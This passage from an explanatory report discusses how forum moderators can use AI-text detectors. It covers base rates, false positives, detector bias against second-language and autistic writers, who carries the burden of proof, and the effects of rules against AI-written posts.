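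Detection is more reliable on long texts. Pangram made no errors on 9,687 texts, so a false positive rate above about 0.03% is unlikely. Even at that rate, about 97% of its flags would be right if only 1% of texts were AI-written. A moderator therefore has good reason to believe a flag on a 750-word English post.

The share of text that is AI-written varies widely, and forums seldom know their own share. La Cava and colleagues found that in 2022–24, the highest monthly share of apparently machine-written comments in any of their discussion communities was 1.28%, on r/politics, while r/teenagers reached 8.5%. They used a strict threshold, so the true shares were probably higher, and AI use has grown since. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

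A forum can estimate its base rate without accusing anybody. If a detector flags a share a of all comments, then a = sp + f(1 − p), and so

p = (a − f) / (s − f)

With GPTZero's rates from the table, a forum that saw 7.1% of its comments flagged would estimate that about 5% were AI-written. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of f. For the years before LLMs were widely used, an open version of Pangram flagged a substantially higher share of web pages than Visokay and colleagues estimated after correcting for detector errors and the make-up of their sample.

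Moderators can also judge an account by several of its comments. If a detector has a false positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least three of a person's ten comments is about one in 9,000. But Saha and colleagues warn that a person's style may trigger the same mistake repeatedly. The errors would then not be independent, and the repeated flags would look like proof against someone who simply writes that way.

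### Who gets accused

The best-known evidence that detectors are less fair to some writers than others comes from Liang and colleagues (2023), a study that is also a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025). They ran seven detectors on essays that second-language writers wrote for the TOEFL, an English test, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-written and hardly any of the Americans'. Second-language writers tend to use a smaller range of words, which makes their sentences more predictable. When the researchers simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of those too.

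Many of today's detectors work differently, but the problem persists in some of them. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that second-language academics had sent to an English editing service before ChatGPT existed. One of the researchers works for that service. The false positive rate was almost zero for Binoculars and nearly 100% for four of the simplest detectors. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% of the manuscripts before a native speaker edited them and 32% after, while MAGE's rate fell from 17% to 8%. Both versions had the same authors and ideas, so the detectors were responding partly to style.

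Park and colleagues tested neither Pangram nor GPTZero, so their results don't show that either is unfair to second-language writers. They also had no native speakers' manuscripts for comparison, and they used the detectors' standard settings. When Saha and colleagues set Fast-DetectGPT's threshold using texts like those they were testing, it flagged only 0.2% of human reports but missed 30% of the fully AI-written ones. Much of the harm may therefore come from people who download a free detector and trust its results at the standard settings.

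Autistic people have reported that others often mistake their writing for AI output. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general forums, using a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When the researchers cut all posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The detector is old, the researchers could only assume that most people posting on autism forums are autistic, and an LLM may have written some of the recent posts.

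A gap of half a percentage point matters more to people who post often. If the errors are independent, someone who writes 50 posts a year has a 58% chance of at least one false flag at the higher rate and 45% at the lower one. Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey doesn't show whether teachers or software made the accusations, and some of the teenagers' accounts may be inaccurate.

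Some accusations of AI writing are really complaints about quality. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia studied 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers and found that some reviewers used "AI-generated" to mean shallow or formulaic, while others gave evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. On a debate forum, using the term as an insult can damage the target's reputation as much as an accusation with evidence would. A moderator of a political forum told Lloyd and colleagues that accusing someone of posting AI text was a form of incivility.

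Even a serious inquiry can leave an innocent writer under suspicion. In May 2026, people accused the writer who later won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the editors for thinking a chatbot could tell. The inquiry ended without a finding of misconduct. Desai and colleagues argue that the editors were "just a few months early", since the newest models can answer such questions well. But editors who relied on such an answer would still need to know what to do if the writer denied using AI.

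### Who has to prove it

A rule that depends on who wrote a comment needs a default for cases where authorship is unclear. Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?*, examines this problem in American law. If the First Amendment doesn't protect AI output, as some scholars argue, courts must decide whether the government has to prove that a disputed post didn't come from a person or the speaker has to prove that it did.

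Branum gives the example of a state that requires a label on machine-generated election advocacy but exempts text that a person wrote or adopted. A campaign volunteer tells an AI agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later the agent writes and publishes a post that nobody has read. A detector may show that an LLM worded the post, and a record attached to the file may show which software produced it, but neither shows whether the volunteer's instruction counts as adopting the post. Branum also says no tool can reliably separate human from machine text at scale. Results from Desai and colleagues four months later show that this claim is too strong for long texts. They don't affect her main point, because even a perfect detector identifies only who or what chose the words.

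She expects institutions that cannot establish authorship to ask a question they can answer, such as whether a real person is present. Personhood credentials can show that, but someone who holds one can still paste in a chatbot's text. Asking the accused to prove their innocence also threatens anonymity, since the easiest way to show that you aren't a bot is to reveal who you are. Detection may threaten anonymity too. Using only the text, Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews from a 2020 conference. Such models recognise people who have published a lot and usually fail with unknown writers, so an official who used one to screen anonymous letters would be more likely to identify a columnist than an ordinary tenant.

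On a private forum, moderators decide who carries the burden of proof. Wikipedia puts it on the editor who wants to keep a suspected passage in an article, which is reasonable for text that should have sources anyway. But someone who typed a comment on a phone has no drafts or sources to show. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that a platform could show moderators how long a user spent editing a post. This would help honest writers, but it would also let the platform watch them write. Moderators can also question the writer, as r/changemyview's moderators try to do, but an AI agent can answer too, so a good reply is weaker evidence than it once was.

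How sure a moderator should be depends on what happens next. Suppose a forum considers it k times as bad to remove a person's comment as to leave an AI-written one in place. If q is the share of flags that are right, removing flagged comments does more good than harm only when q > k(1 − q), which means

q > k / (k + 1)

If k is 9, at least 90% of flags must be right. Pangram's verdicts on short reviews meet this standard if 5% of comments are AI-written, but not if 1% are. If k is 99, at least 99% of flags must be right. When 5% of comments are AI-written, a detector that catches 90% of them would then need a false positive rate below 0.05%. A city that consults its residents once on a rent cap has reason to set k high, because a person it wrongly excludes may get no other chance to comment. Asking the author about a comment or attaching a label they can dispute does less harm than removing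 it, so k is lower and a forum can act on weaker evidence.

If the department's figure of 77% was correct, about 27,600 of the 120,000 responses to the UK vaping consultation were genuine. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% would have excluded about 140 of them. If each came from a different person, about 140 people would have lost their say without learning that anyone had accused them.

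### Rules without full enforcement

Seven of the fifteen moderators said that AI-generated posts had become less common after their communities made rules against them. Nobody has checked this independently, and the drop could be partly due to the novelty wearing off. But it is plausible that the rules helped, since many people who posted AI text meant well. One moderator said that some r/AskHistorians users turned to ChatGPT because they wanted to contribute but lacked the knowledge. Such people can learn from a clear rule that a weaker answer of their own, or no answer, would be more welcome.

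A rule has less effect on people who intend to deceive, and none on an automated account whose operator ignores it. An r/explainlikeimfive moderator said, "Bots obviously don't read rules." The members of r/CryptoCurrency first allowed partly AI-written posts if the author disclosed the AI use. Many authors didn't, and the members voted for a ban. A ban relies on the honesty of the same authors, but it saves moderators from arguing about how much AI is too much.

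When a rule does persuade honest users to stop posting AI-written comments, a smaller share of flags are correct. If AI-written comments fall from 5% to 2% of the total, the share of Pangram's flags on short comments that are correct falls from 91% to 80%, and the imaginary moderator's falls from 10% to 4%. Moderators who keep removing as many comments as before will therefore remove more that people wrote. r/RealOrAI's experience suggests that a community may become more suspicious over time whether or not it becomes more accurate.

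How much honest users lose also depends on what the rule covers. They lose little from a ban on wholly generated posts, and moderators can enforce it on long posts with few mistakes. Second-language writers who obey a ban on AI editing lose a good deal, while people who ignore it will often escape notice. Readers who judge by style will then probably prefer the polished comment that broke the rule to the honest writer's awkward one.
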